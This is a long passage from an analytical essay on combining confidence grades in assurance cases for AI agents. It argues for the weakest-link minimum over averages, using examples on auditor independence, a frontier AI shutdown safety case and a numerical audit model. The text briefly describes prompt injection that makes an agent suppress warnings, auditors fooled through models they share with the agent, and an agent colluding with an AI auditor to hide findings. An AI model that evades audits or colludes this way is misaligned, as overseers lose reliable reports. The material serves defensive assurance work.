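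cap = min(lowest grade among the other necessary dimensions, max(grade of argument A, grade of argument B))

If an argument has several necessary dimensions of its own, its grade is the lowest of their grades. In the example, the spending limit enters as max(Weak, Strong), which is Strong. If observability is also necessary and graded Moderate, the cap for the whole claim is Moderate.

Researchers on assurance cases already distinguish complementary premises from redundant ones. *Safety arguments and confidence quantification*, from the French research laboratory LAAS, makes this distinction for premises that support the same statement and proposes mathematical rules for combining confidence in them. In *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024) also develop a purely qualitative method, which is closer to grades that give only an order.

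*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example that divides confidence in each claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. The belief that the first of two alternative safety measures works is 0.76, and for the second it is 0.57. The belief that at least one works is 0.76 + 0.57 − (0.76 × 0.57), or about 0.90. Multiplying this by 0.95, the belief in the step from the safety measures to the conclusion, gives 0.85. With only the first measure, the result would be 0.76 × 0.95, or about 0.72. The inputs are invented for illustration, but the example shows how much belief a second argument can add.

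That extra credit requires the two bodies of evidence to be independent. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is often not independent in practice, for example when several metrics use the same dataset or AI model. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* cites research on why diverse evidence may not provide independent support. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a hand-written checking program that shares no AI model with the agent it audits. If both read records through the same faulty connector, both can miss the same data.

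Taking the better grade assumes less, because it gives no credit for having two arguments. It assumes only that the better argument would still hold if the other failed. The prepaid card argument would not meet this condition if the payment gate controlled how much money the company loaded onto the card. The gate would then be necessary to both arguments, so its Weak grade would have to count in both.

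Taking the better grade is also wrong when two tests examine the same safeguard. If one test shows that the bank refused every payment above the card's limit, and another shows that two simultaneous payments got through, the second result is evidence that the limit can fail. A reviewer can't set it aside in favour of the first. Herd and colleagues use different rules for combining several sources of evidence about one claim and for combining alternative ways to make a claim true.

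## Why a minimum and not an average

Once a reviewer has decided which dimensions a claim needs, the most familiar way to combine their grades is to average them, but the average can differ sharply from the minimum. Suppose grades run from 0 for Absent to 3 for Strong, and a claim needs observability, fidelity and containment. One test campaign has full logs, a faithful copy of the real sites and no evidence of containment (3, 3, 0). A more mediocre campaign has grades of (2, 1, 2). The first campaign has the higher average, 2 against 1.67, despite having no evidence of containment, while the second has the higher minimum, 1 against 0.

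### When every support is needed

The simplest reason to use the minimum is that the reviewer chose each dimension because the argument for the claim would fail without it. Better logs don't limit what an agent can spend, so a 3 for observability can't make up for a 0 for containment. An average of 2 treats the scores as if it could.

The company's six grades from the previous section (two Strong, one Moderate, two Weak and one Absent) average 1.67, which is close to Moderate. If its engineers spend a month making the copied sites more faithful and fidelity rises from Moderate to Strong, the average rises to 1.83, but the cap stays at Absent because nobody has tested a spending limit. A company judged by the average could improve its result by working on whatever was easiest to improve.

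Singh and colleagues give a similar profile for the claim that an attack detector tested on SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for security research, would protect a different plant. Observability, containment and network realism are Strong, but there is only Weak evidence that the test attacks represent those the target plant would face and that results carry over between plants. The five grades average 2.2, better than Moderate, but the cap is Weak. Because two dimensions tie for the lowest grade, improving only one would leave the cap where it is.

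Because the claim needs each of its supports, it can be no stronger than the weakest one. This ceiling alone doesn't imply the minimum, since a rule that always returned Absent would also respect it. We also have to assume that raising a grade never lowers the result, and that combining equal grades gives that same grade. Take the grades (3, 1, 2). If all three were 1, the result would be 1. Raising two of them back to 3 and 2 cannot lower the result, and the ceiling keeps it from rising above 1, so it is still 1. The same reasoning works for any list of grades.

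The minimum gives six Moderate grades the same result as one, which is open to question. Six Moderate grades mean that the evidence is incomplete in six places, and this arguably leaves more doubt than one gap would. A rule that multiplies confidence accounts for the extra doubt. Necessity is therefore a strong reason to claim no more than the minimum, but a weaker reason to claim the minimum itself.

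Someone could also accept that an Absent grade is fatal and still want to average the other grades. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a proposed architecture for running and governing AI agents, Sharma and Shah (2026) use a two-stage method of this kind to choose which model or service should do a task. They first remove every candidate that fails a hard requirement, such as authorisation or the permitted location of the data, and then rank the others by a weighted sum of qualities such as fit, trust, speed and cost. In their hypothetical example, the service with the best fit and the highest confidence is removed at the first stage because it is in the wrong region.

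This method would reject a deployment claim scored (3, 3, 0) but give one scored (3, 3, 1) an average of 2.33. That average is too high if the third dimension is containment, because good logs don't make a poorly supported payment limit more dependable.

### Grades that only give an order

Averaging also assumes that the steps between grades are equal, but the grades have only an order. A reviewer who thinks the step from no evidence to some evidence is the largest could label the grades 0, 5, 6 and 7 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3 without changing their order. The table compares two campaigns, each graded on two dimensions, under both sets of labels.

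| Grades | Average with 0, 1, 2, 3 | Average with 0, 5, 6, 7 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent, Strong | 1.5 | 3.5 | Absent |
| Weak, Weak | 1 | 5 | Weak |

The average ranks the campaign with one Strong grade higher under the first labels and the campaign with two Weak grades higher under the second, although the evidence is the same in both columns. The minimum ranks the campaign with two Weak grades higher whichever labels the reviewer uses.

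*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) sets out the general result. A comparison between combined grades is meaningful on an ordered scale only if it stays the same under every relabelling that preserves the order. Comparisons between arithmetic means fail this test. Suppose we also require a rule to treat all dimensions alike, never give a lower result when a grade rises, and return the common grade when all grades are equal. Then, apart from special cases at the ends of the scale, only the order statistics pass. These pick out the lowest grade, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest.

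The fact that grades are only ordered is a reason not to average them, but it doesn't favour the minimum over the median, which also relies only on order. The reason to choose the minimum is that the claim depends on every dimension, and the minimum is the only order statistic that can never exceed the grade of any of them. The median of (3, 3, 0), for example, is 3, even though one dimension has a grade of 0.

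If a rule may treat dimensions differently, more rules remain valid after relabelling, namely those that use only minima and maxima. Mathematicians call them lattice polynomials, and *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) describes the order statistics as the symmetric ones among them. The previous section's formula for two alternative safeguards takes the better of their two grades, then the minimum of that grade and the rest. It is therefore a lattice polynomial and also remains valid after relabelling.

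Many comparisons of averages don't depend on the labels given to the grades. A campaign with (2, 3) has a higher average than one with (1, 2) under any labels, because both its better grade and its worse grade are higher. With two dimensions, the labels matter only when one campaign has both the higher best grade and the lower worst grade. The average and the minimum can rank two campaigns in opposite order only in those same cases.

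An organisation with enough field records might be able to justify particular numbers, for example by estimating how much a Moderate rather than a Weak grade for containment had reduced its losses. An average of such numbers would no longer depend on an arbitrary choice of labels, but the objection from necessity would still apply.

### Whether "Moderate" means the same on every dimension

The minimum also has a measurement problem, because relabelling the grades can change its rankings unless the reviewer relabels every dimension in the same way. Suppose one campaign has Weak fidelity and Strong containment, or (1, 3), and another has Moderate for both, or (2, 2). The second campaign has the higher minimum. A reviewer then splits Absent fidelity into three levels because the bottom of the scale is too coarse, which moves every higher fidelity grade up by two. The campaigns now have (3, 3)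 and (4, 2), so the first has the higher minimum, although the evidence has not changed.

The minimum assumes that a given grade means a comparable level on each dimension. An average assumes this too, and also that the steps between grades are equal. Marichal and Mesiar show that if reviewers may relabel the grades on each dimension separately, then, leaving aside the ends of the scale, any rule that returns the common grade when all grades are equal must depend on only one dimension. A reviewer who doubts that the grades are comparable should keep the full list of grades instead of combining them.

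A result of Absent is easier to defend than the other results. If the lowest grade on every dimension means that the required evidence is missing, reviewers can tell whether any dimension has that grade without comparing the higher levels. A veto for Absent therefore still holds if someone relabels the higher grades on each dimension separately. Deciding whether Weak fidelity is worse than Moderate containment, however, requires comparing the two scales.

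Singh and colleagues define the grades in the same terms throughout, so the grades are reasonably comparable as descriptions of evidence. The consequences of a gap can still differ a great deal. An agent with a Moderate grade for fidelity might fail a few more orders than expected, while one with a Moderate grade for containment might empty an account.

### An opponent who chooses where to attack

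Ghanem and Al-Bander give another argument for the minimum, based on how they grade audits of AI agents. They use three axes: principal independence (who controls the auditor), substrate independence (which models, tools, safety filters and hosting are shared) and evidence independence (how well the records resist tampering). The table summarizes their criteria.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | Who could still alter the evidence unnoticed |
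|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review themselves | The same model version, prompts, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the agent |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or provider who keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | A provider who invents records before they enter a tamper-evident log |
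| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No learned component, and no data path | Someone who breaks the trusted hardware that produces the records |

Their Proposition 4.4 concerns an adversary who wants a favourable audit opinion that the agent does not deserve. If this adversary may attack any single axis, the assurance from the audit cannot exceed the lowest of the three grades, so any combined score above that grade overstates the assurance.

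The proof treats each grade as the strongest adversary that the axis can resist. Someone who controls the auditor can get any opinion signed. If the auditor shares the agent's components, a trick that fools one is likely to fool both. Someone who can rewrite the records can make them support any story. Since one success is enough, a sensible adversary attacks wherever the resistance is lowest. For example, a regulator might appoint an auditor who uses the agent's own model and relies on its reports. The grades are (3, 0, 0), which average 1, but the audit gives no protection against someone who exploits the shared model or the reports.

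The argument also applies to the company's agent. A thief who plants an instruction on a web page gains nothing by attacking the well-kept logs, and will look for a payment that no limit blocks.

The proof also depends on the grades being comparable. It fits the evidence axis best, because each evidence grade detects every kind of tampering that the grade below detects and at least one more. For the other axes, Ghanem and Al-Bander have to interpret "strongest adversary" more loosely, as the strength of the auditor's incentives or the amount of shared failure that the audit can tolerate. They acknowledge that the lowest grade may not mark the weakest part of an audit. In an audit graded (1, 2, 3), the lowest grade is for control of the auditor. In their illustrative numerical model, such an auditor reports 60% of the faults it finds. But it finds only 50.9% of the faults that the agent missed,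 because it still shares some of the agent's blind spots, so the larger loss is on the axis graded 2.

The adversary argument has little force when nobody is trying to cause harm, because the frequency of each kind of fault then matters, and the lowest grade doesn't measure frequency. Suppose that 95 of every 100 mistaken payments by the company's agent are too large, and a payment gate stops all of these. The other five duplicate earlier payments, and nothing stops them. The controls then catch 95% of accidental errors, but a thief who learned about the gap would use duplicate payments every time, and the controls would catch none of them. Even without an adversary, an accidental fault can still defeat a claim that lacks a necessary support.

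The argument also fails when an attack has to defeat several defences in turn. To drain an account, an attacker may need to get a planted instruction past a filter and then get the payment past a gate. If the filter is Weak and the gate is Strong, the attacker still has to beat the Strong gate. The higher grade therefore applies, as it did for the two alternative spending limits in the previous section, unless the same trick defeats both the filter and the gate.

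An attacker may not be able to reach the weakest point. For example, someone who can edit a web page but has no access to the provider's servers cannot rewrite the provider's logs. For that attacker, the relevant minimum covers only the axes they can reach.

### When an average is the better choice

Averages are the right tool for estimating typical performance. If 90% of the company's orders are purchases and 10% are returns, and the agent completes 96% of purchases and 60% of returns, it will complete about 92.4% of all orders. A manager deciding how many human staff to keep needs that figure. The minimum, 60%, would be a poor forecast of an ordinary week. Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly advise readers not to use their minimum grade to estimate how many faults an audit will find on average.

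An average, or another rule that allows trade-offs, also suits qualities that can compensate for one another. Tests on live websites are noisier than tests on copies, but engineers can offset the noise with more runs. The standard error of a success rate averaged over n independent runs is s/√n, where s measures the variation between runs. If s doubles, four times as many runs restore the original precision. A rule based only on the worse of the two qualities, noise per run and number of runs, would not account for this trade-off. But more runs don't correct a systematic error. If the copied checkout page never rejects an address, ten thousand runs on it will not show how the agent responds to a rejection.

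Strength on one axis can offset partial weakness on another, even when both seem necessary. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, the chance that an audit finds and reports certain faults is the chance of finding them multiplied by the chance of reporting them. An internal team with a top grade for substrate independence finds 85.9% and reports 60% of what it finds, which gives 51.6%. An outside firm with a grade of 2 for both control and substrate finds 50.9% and reports 90% of that, which gives 45.8%. The internal team does better despite its lower minimum because it finds enough extra faults to make up for those it doesn't report. Total failure on either axis can't be offset, because the product would be zero.

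### A geometric mean with a floor

Sharma and Shah propose a rule for such partial compensation. Their architecture combines several confidence scores between 0 and 1 when it checks an agent's work. The scores cover, for example, how clear the request was, how fresh the data are and how well calibrated the model is. The combined score is a weighted geometric mean:

C = max(ε, c₁)^α₁ × max(ε, c₂)^α₂ × … × max(ε, cₖ)^αₖ

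Here c₁ to cₖ are the scores, and the weights α₁ to αₖ add up to 1. The floor ε is a small positive number that replaces any score below it, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole result zero. The table gives results for two equally weighted scores with a floor of 0.01.

| Scores | Average | Geometric mean with floor | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
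| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The average is the same in all three rows. The geometric mean falls as the scores move apart, but less than the minimum does.

When the scores are close together, the choice between a geometric mean and an ordinary average hardly matters. In Sharma and Shah's worked example, eight equally weighted scores range from 0.84 to 1.00. Their geometric mean is 0.91, just above the required 0.90, and their ordinary average is 0.92. A minimum rule with the same threshold would have rejected the result, because the lowest score is 0.84. The architecture accepts it with a warning, because the scores for the model and the data fall below a separate threshold for individual components. The combined score has an uncertainty range of 0.87 to 0.94, so a policy that required the lower end to reach 0.90 would also have rejected the result.

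A bad score has less effect on a geometric mean when there are more components. If seven of eight equally weighted scores are 1, the eighth can be as low as about 0.43 and the result will still reach 0.90, because 0.9⁸ is about 0.43. If the eighth score is zero, a floor of 0.01 gives a result of 0.56, and a floor of one in a million gives 0.18. Sharma and Shah don't fix a value for the floor, so whoever sets it decides how heavily a missing support counts.

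They also point out that the formula does not correct badly calibrated scores and that it counts evidence twice when two scores are derived from the same evidence. They leave detailed rules on both problems to a later specification and have not tested the architecture in a large-scale study.

The geometric mean needs more than an ordering of the scores, and it suits quantities with a true zero and meaningful ratios, such as weights or durations. For these it has an advantage over the minimum, because changing the units on one dimension multiplies every combined score by the same factor and leaves the ranking intact. Marichal and Mesiar report that, for such quantities measured in independent units, products of powers are the only continuous rules that remain meaningful. A fixed floor can make the ranking depend on the units, since the floor does not change with them. The four grades lack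 meaningful ratios. Nobody can say that Strong evidence is three times as good as Weak evidence, so a geometric mean of the labels 1 and 3 would be as arbitrary as their average.

Even with good numerical scores, a geometric mean is too high for necessary dimensions, because it exceeds the lowest score whenever the scores above the floor differ. Sharma and Shah avoid part of this problem by checking hard requirements separately. In their architecture, a high confidence score cannot make up for an agent's lack of permission to read a customer's file.

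## What the minimum means for probabilities

A cap of Moderate on a claim doesn't correspond to a particular chance of safety, because the grades are only ranked. People do attach probabilities to the parts of an assurance case, though, and applying the weakest-link rule to these gives an upper limit on the probability of the conclusion. If the least certain of three supports has a 60% chance of holding, the conclusion has at most a 60% chance. As an estimate, 60% is usually too high, and the error tends to grow with the number of supports.

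### Bounds on the chance that every support holds

Suppose a reviewer assigns probability 0.95 to the logs of the company's agent being complete, 0.90 to the copied sites being faithful enough, and 0.60 to the spending limit working. The argument for giving the agent real accounts needs all three to hold. The probability that they all hold also depends on how their failures overlap, so these numbers only set bounds on it.

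All three can hold only in situations where the spending limit works, so the chance cannot exceed 0.60. For the lower limit, we add up the doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence: 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.55. The chance that at least one support fails is no more than this total, so the chance that all hold is at least 0.45. For n supports with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the same reasoning gives the Fréchet bounds:

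max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The zero is needed because the doubts can add up to more than one, which would otherwise make the lower bound negative. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves the lower bound by adding supports one at a time. Here, the logs and the copies are both good with probability at least 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85, and including the spending limit lowers the bound to 0.85 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.45. *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2016) states that any value between the two bounds is possible.

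Suppose there are 100 equally likely situations. The logs are incomplete in 5 of them, the copies are misleading in 10, and the spending limit fails in 40. If the 5 and the 10 all fall within the 40, the other 60 have no failures, which matches the minimum. If no two failures occur in the same situation, 55 situations have a failure and 45 have none, which matches the sum of doubts. If the failures are independent, about 51 situations have none, which matches the product. The average of 0.82 is impossible because the spending limit works in only 60 situations.

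| Rule | 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 | Fifteen supports at 0.95 | When the result equals the chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.82 | 0.95 | Only when all the probabilities are equal and the supports always fail together |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.95 | Whenever the weakest support holds, so do all the others |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.46 | The supports are independent |
| Sum of doubts | 0.45 | 0.25 | No two supports ever fail together |

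The minimum is the highest value that probability theory allows for an argument that needs all its supports, even though it is more cautious than the average. With fifteen supports at 0.95, matching the number of dimensions Singh and colleagues use, the minimum is 0.95, but if the supports are independent, the argument is more likely to fail than to hold. With twenty such supports, the doubts add up to 1, so subtracting them from 1 leaves zero, while the minimum is still 0.95. These figures illustrate the earlier worry that six Moderate grades leave more doubt than one.

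Common causes of error raise the probability that all three judgements are right towards the minimum. If one team tested the logs, the copies and the spending limit on the wrong version of the software, all three judgements could be wrong together. Competition for resources can lower the probability below the product, because a team with a single month may get the logs right by neglecting the spending limit. A reviewer who knows nothing about the dependence can therefore conclude only that the probability lies between one minus the sum of the doubts and the minimum.

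### How Assurance 2.0 combines confidence

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) describe a method for building and judging assurance cases. They ask engineers to make each step of the argument deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if its subclaims are. They also ask engineers to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the case, and either answer them or change the system. To combine confidence, they multiply the figures for independent subclaims. For dependent ones, they suggest a Bayesian network, which models how uncertain quantities depend on one another. If a step is not deductive, they take the doubt in the parent claim to be no greater than the sum of the doubts in its subclaims, a bound they note is often very conservative.

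Bloomfield and Rushby call confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon and recommend about the same high confidence in every claim. They don't spell out why, but one possible reason is that when confidences are multiplied, a given improvement raises the product most if it is made to the weakest claim. In the example above, raising the 0.60 by five points increases the product from 0.513 to 0.556, while raising the 0.90 by five points increases it only to 0.542. The second improvement would have no effect under the minimum, and either one would add exactly five points under the sum of doubts. "Weakest link" therefore has a milder meaning here than in the minimum rule, because improving the stronger claims still raises the product.

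In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) have reviewers first decide, yes or no, whether the argument is sound. Reviewers calculate probabilities only after that, mainly to judge the doubts that remain and to assess less critical systems, where it may be reasonable to accept some doubt in return for less work.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use, because the calculated confidence shrinks at each level of the argument and hardly reflects what the argument contains. They now choose the formula based on why a step has several subclaims.

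When two subclaims address the same concern by different methods, the combined doubt is the product of their separate doubts. Suppose engineers are 95% confident from testing, and 90% confident from static analysis (examining the code without running it), that a program has no unreachable code. The combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which gives 99.5% confidence. This is then multiplied by their confidence that the two methods are independent. If that is 90%, the result is about 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. This seems too harsh, since finding that the methods overlap would not make the tests any worse.

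When the subclaims cover separate situations, the new formula is a weighted average. In one example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. This is right if exactly one of those situations will arise. For example, the next order the company's agent handles will be either a purchase or a return. Over a year the agent will handle both, so a claim about the whole year requires both subclaims to be true, and the Fréchet bounds apply again.

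### A fragment of a frontier AI safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the earlier formulas to an argument that an AI system cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. They expect more capable systems to need other kinds of argument, but the arithmetic would be the same for any argument that needs all its parts to be true.

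The example is a small fragment, the claim that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the system offline. It rests on three subclaims, each with its own evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is relevant. For example, a successful test of the shutdown procedure matters only if it was representative of real conditions. A seventh component states that the activities covered by the three subclaims follow one another without delay. The values are hypothetical.

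| Component | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Staff update the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day after the safety case fails | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The three activities follow one another without delay | (none) | 0.8 |

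Multiplying across the rows gives 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56 for the subclaims. The product of these three and the final 0.8 is 0.17. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so subtracting them from 1 under the sum-of-doubts rule gives -0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero. The minimum of the same seven values is 0.6, and their average is 0.79. An executive could therefore see a confidence figure as low as zero or as high as almost 80% for the same evidence, depending on the rule.

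Barrett and colleagues then asked what an overall confidence of 0.95 would require. If any one component is at 0.95, it accounts for all the doubt permitted, so the other six must be certain. If the components share the doubt equally, each needs about 0.993, whether the confidences are multiplied or the doubts are added. They consider such confidence extremely hard to achieve for any claim in the fragment, and the full safety case has many more claims. Seven components at 0.95 would satisfy a minimum rule with a threshold of 0.95, but multiplying their confidences gives only 0.70, and adding their doubts gives 0.65 overall.

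The study also shows how the rules respond to new evidence. One defeater is that some novel attacks have gone undetected for many weeks. Another is that managers under pressure may ignore the shutdown procedure. If engineers refuted the first, and confidence from the monitoring evidence rose to 0.85, the product would rise from 0.17 to 0.25 and the minimum from 0.6 to 0.7. Refuting the second would raise the product only to 0.20 and would not change the minimum.

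Two cautions apply to the low results. First, the product assumes independence, which Barrett and colleagues point out is doubtful because the same budget, staff and research may support all three activities. They are mistaken in saying that the sum of doubts also assumes independence. The sum gives a valid lower limit under any dependence, and Bloomfield and Rushby present it as the calculation for correlated claims. Second, a more thorough case, with more of its assumptions written down, will score lower than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby have suggested adjusting the result by hand to allow for this, but such an adjustment is hard for anyone else to reproduce.

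Barrett and colleagues conclude that the numbers are hard to justify, but that producing them can improve a safety case. According to Rushby, Arcadia Impact, where they did the study, has since used Assurance 2.0 in an external review of Google DeepMind's own inability case.

### When the argument fails but the claim is true

The seven-day claim can be true even if one of its supports is false. Suppose monitoring takes two days to detect an attack instead of one, but the staff update the safety case in three days instead of five, and shutdown takes one day. The system is offline after six days, so the claim is true, even though the argument for it failed because it relied on detection within a day.

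So the Fréchet upper bound limits the chance that all the supports hold, and the chance that the deployment claim D is true can be higher:

P(D) = P(all hold) × P(D if all hold) + P(some fail) × P(D if some fail)

For the company's agent, suppose the chance that all three supports hold is the product, 0.51, and that D is certain when they do. If D would still be true 80% of the time when some support fails, perhaps because expensive mistakes are rare anyway, then P(D) is 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.8, or about 0.90, well above the minimum of 0.60.

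The company still can't assert D with 90% confidence based on its tests. Most of the extra confidence comes from the 80%, which is a guess about what happens when the evidence is wrong. If the company has evidence for that figure, such as records showing that expensive mistakes are rare, it has a second argument, which a reviewer can also grade. The cap limits what the company may claim from the first argument, but it does not mean that the agent is dangerous.

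Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, warn that non-experts may wrongly take 0.93 confidence in a safety claim to mean a 0.07 probability of system failure. The 0.07 includes every way the argument could be mistaken, and in many of these nothing bad would happen.

For decisions about risk, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a "chain of confidence", which uses both parts of the calculation:

R = C × R₁ + (1 − C) × R₂

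Here C is the confidence that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is correct, and R₂ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose a company is 90% confident in its argument, and estimates the yearly chance of a serious loss at 0.1% if the argument is correct and 5% if it is wrong. The overall risk R is then 0.59%, almost six times R₁, and most of it comes from the 10% chance that the argument is wrong. If nobody can estimate R₂, the cautious choice is to assume that the loss is certain if the argument is wrong, which raises R to about 10%.

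### Subjective logic

A single probability also hides whether a doubt comes from missing evidence or from bad news. Subjective logic, which Herd and colleagues apply to assurance cases, keeps belief, disbelief and uncertainty apart. If r observations favour a claim and s count against it, then:

belief = r / (r + s + W), disbelief = s / (r + s + W), uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

W, which is usually 2, determines how quickly evidence reduces the uncertainty. The expected probability is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. The base rate is the probability one would assign before seeing any evidence, often 0.5. The table applies this calculation to tests of whether the company's spending limit will refuse the next excessive payment.

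| Test record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 refused, none got through | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 80 refused, 8 got through | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The last two records have the same expected probability, but the company needs more tests after eight refusals and needs to repair the limit after eight breaches. The 0.50 for an untested limit comes entirely from the base rate, which is a good reason not to report the expected probability alone.

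For supports that must all hold, subjective logic uses a form of multiplication, so its results resemble the product rather than the minimum. Herd and colleagues require the opinions to be independent, meaning they rest on separate bodies of evidence. Even then, the supports themselves may not fail independently. For example, two teams might test the payment limit and the logging with separate data, but a single server failure could still disable both.

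Subjective logic can also represent an argument that fails even though its conclusion is true. To move from a premise to a conclusion, a reviewer must supply two opinions about the conclusion, one assuming the premise holds and one assuming it doesn't. These opinions play the same role as the two conditional probabilities in the formula for P(D), and the reviewer has to justify both.

Older models left out some of these distinctions. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) sets disbelief to zero for every element, so anything short of full confidence counts as uncertainty. When complementary supports have full weights, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each support. With lower weights, the conclusion can keep some confidence even when one support has none. Lower weights may suit a hazard with minor consequences,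 but they would be wrong for a support without which the argument fails.

### Fuzzy grades and a rule for each step

Certus, a small programming language for assurance cases, is closer to the graded approach. Its users express confidence in words such as "low", "med" and "very high", and each word stands for a fuzzy set, a set to which a number can belong partly. In one example, values from 0.6 to 0.8 fully count as "high", while those from 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.9 partly count.

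The case's author then writes a rule for each step of the argument. The rule can take the minimum or maximum, or list the result for each combination of grades. One case can therefore use a minimum where every support is necessary and a maximum where either of two supports is enough. Diemert and Weber give an example in which the conclusion is graded low whenever confidence in either premise overlaps with "low". A reviewer can read each rule beside the step it governs and object if it doesn't fit.

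This flexibility also makes it easier to choose a bad rule. Certus's built-in FUSE operation scores the seven standard grades from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", averages the scores and rounds down. A "med" and a "very low" give "low", where the minimum would give "very low", and a "certain" and a "zero" give "med". An author who applied FUSE to complete logs and a missing spending limit would make the error that the minimum rule is meant to prevent. Diemert and Weber demonstrate the language on part of an assurance case like those car manufacturers write, but they have not yet shown that reviewers who use it reach better or more consistent judgements.

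### Graydon and Holloway's criticism

The best-known challenge to this arithmetic comes from Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 proposals for quantifying confidence in assurance cases. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, five used Bayesian networks, five used theories of evidence related to subjective logic, and two used other methods. Graydon and Holloway altered the proposers' own examples and found that every method could produce implausible results.

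In one of several such counterexamples from Bloomfield and Rushby, an argument has about 20 subclaims, 19 with high confidence and one with very low confidence. Many methods still give the conclusion high confidence. For instance, if 19 subclaims are at 0.95 and one is at 0.05, the average is 0.91 and the minimum is 0.05.

Another counterexample shows that the average depends on how engineers divide up an argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%, while the minimum stays at 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because anyone who divided a test campaign into ten parts would have less confidence in each part than in the whole.

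But the minimum has a similar weakness. Suppose a reviewer divides a support at 0.95 into ten independent, equally likely parts that must all hold. Each part then has a probability of about 0.995, so the minimum rises from 0.95 to 0.995 even though the product is still 0.95. A company could therefore raise its cap by dividing a doubtful support into enough parts that each one looks strong.

In a third counterexample, which uses a Bayesian network, confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, but confidence that the system is safe falls only from about 90.0% to 86.4%. This is hard to defend as a measure of the argument, since a list that is almost certainly incomplete supports very little. The formula that Bloomfield and Rushby prefer multiplies confidence in the list by confidence in the rest of the argument, so the result would drop to 0.009%.

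Their main reply is that nobody using Assurance 2.0 would calculate a probability in such cases, because reviewers would already have rejected a subclaim at 5%, or a list at 0.01%, when they checked whether the argument was sound. This answers the extreme examples well, since the soundness check in effect applies a weakest-link rule before anyone calculates. It works less well for subclaims that only just pass. If reviewers accept one subclaim at 0.70 alongside 19 at 0.95, the average is 0.94, and people will notice the doubtful subclaim only if they look at the separate values. Bloomfield and Rushby do want people to look at them, and regard finding such subclaims as one of the main benefits of the exercise.

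They also argue that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. As an example of numbers misleading, they cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers trusted numerical risk estimates over their engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather. A cap of "Moderate" reported without the criteria behind it could be misread in the same way as "fair chance".

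Some methods avoid probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes Baconian probability, which only counts resolved defeaters. A result of 9|10 means engineers have resolved nine of the ten they identified. The count is easy to check, but it can hide a weak link as an average does, because the unresolved defeater might be the one that matters.

None of these replies supplies the evidence that Graydon and Holloway found missing. They noted that proponents usually illustrate their methods with examples rather than testing them in controlled experiments or against historical records, and they wanted further validation before anyone relied on such methods for critical systems. Practitioners seem to share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively, five had no clear opinion,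 and one was positive. That one had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

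## Testing the minimum against other rules in a numerical model

Graydon and Holloway wanted evidence that rules for combining confidence work, and a numerical study of the minimum provides a little. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how many faults an audit would report under each combination of grades that their rubric allows, and compared these numbers with the scores from the minimum, the average and the product. Because they chose the model's parameters rather than measuring them, the study shows which rule does best under their assumptions but doesn't show how many faults a real audit would find.

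### How the model works

The audited system is an imaginary AI agent that checks a company's purchases by matching orders, invoices and delivery records. An auditor looks for faults that the agent missed, of four kinds:

- Injection: a supplier's note contains an instruction that makes the agent suppress a warning.
- Duplicate invoice: a second invoice for the same goods has different payee details.
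- Rewritten log: an operator alters the record of warnings afterwards.
- Collusion: the agent and an AI auditor secretly coordinate to hide a finding.

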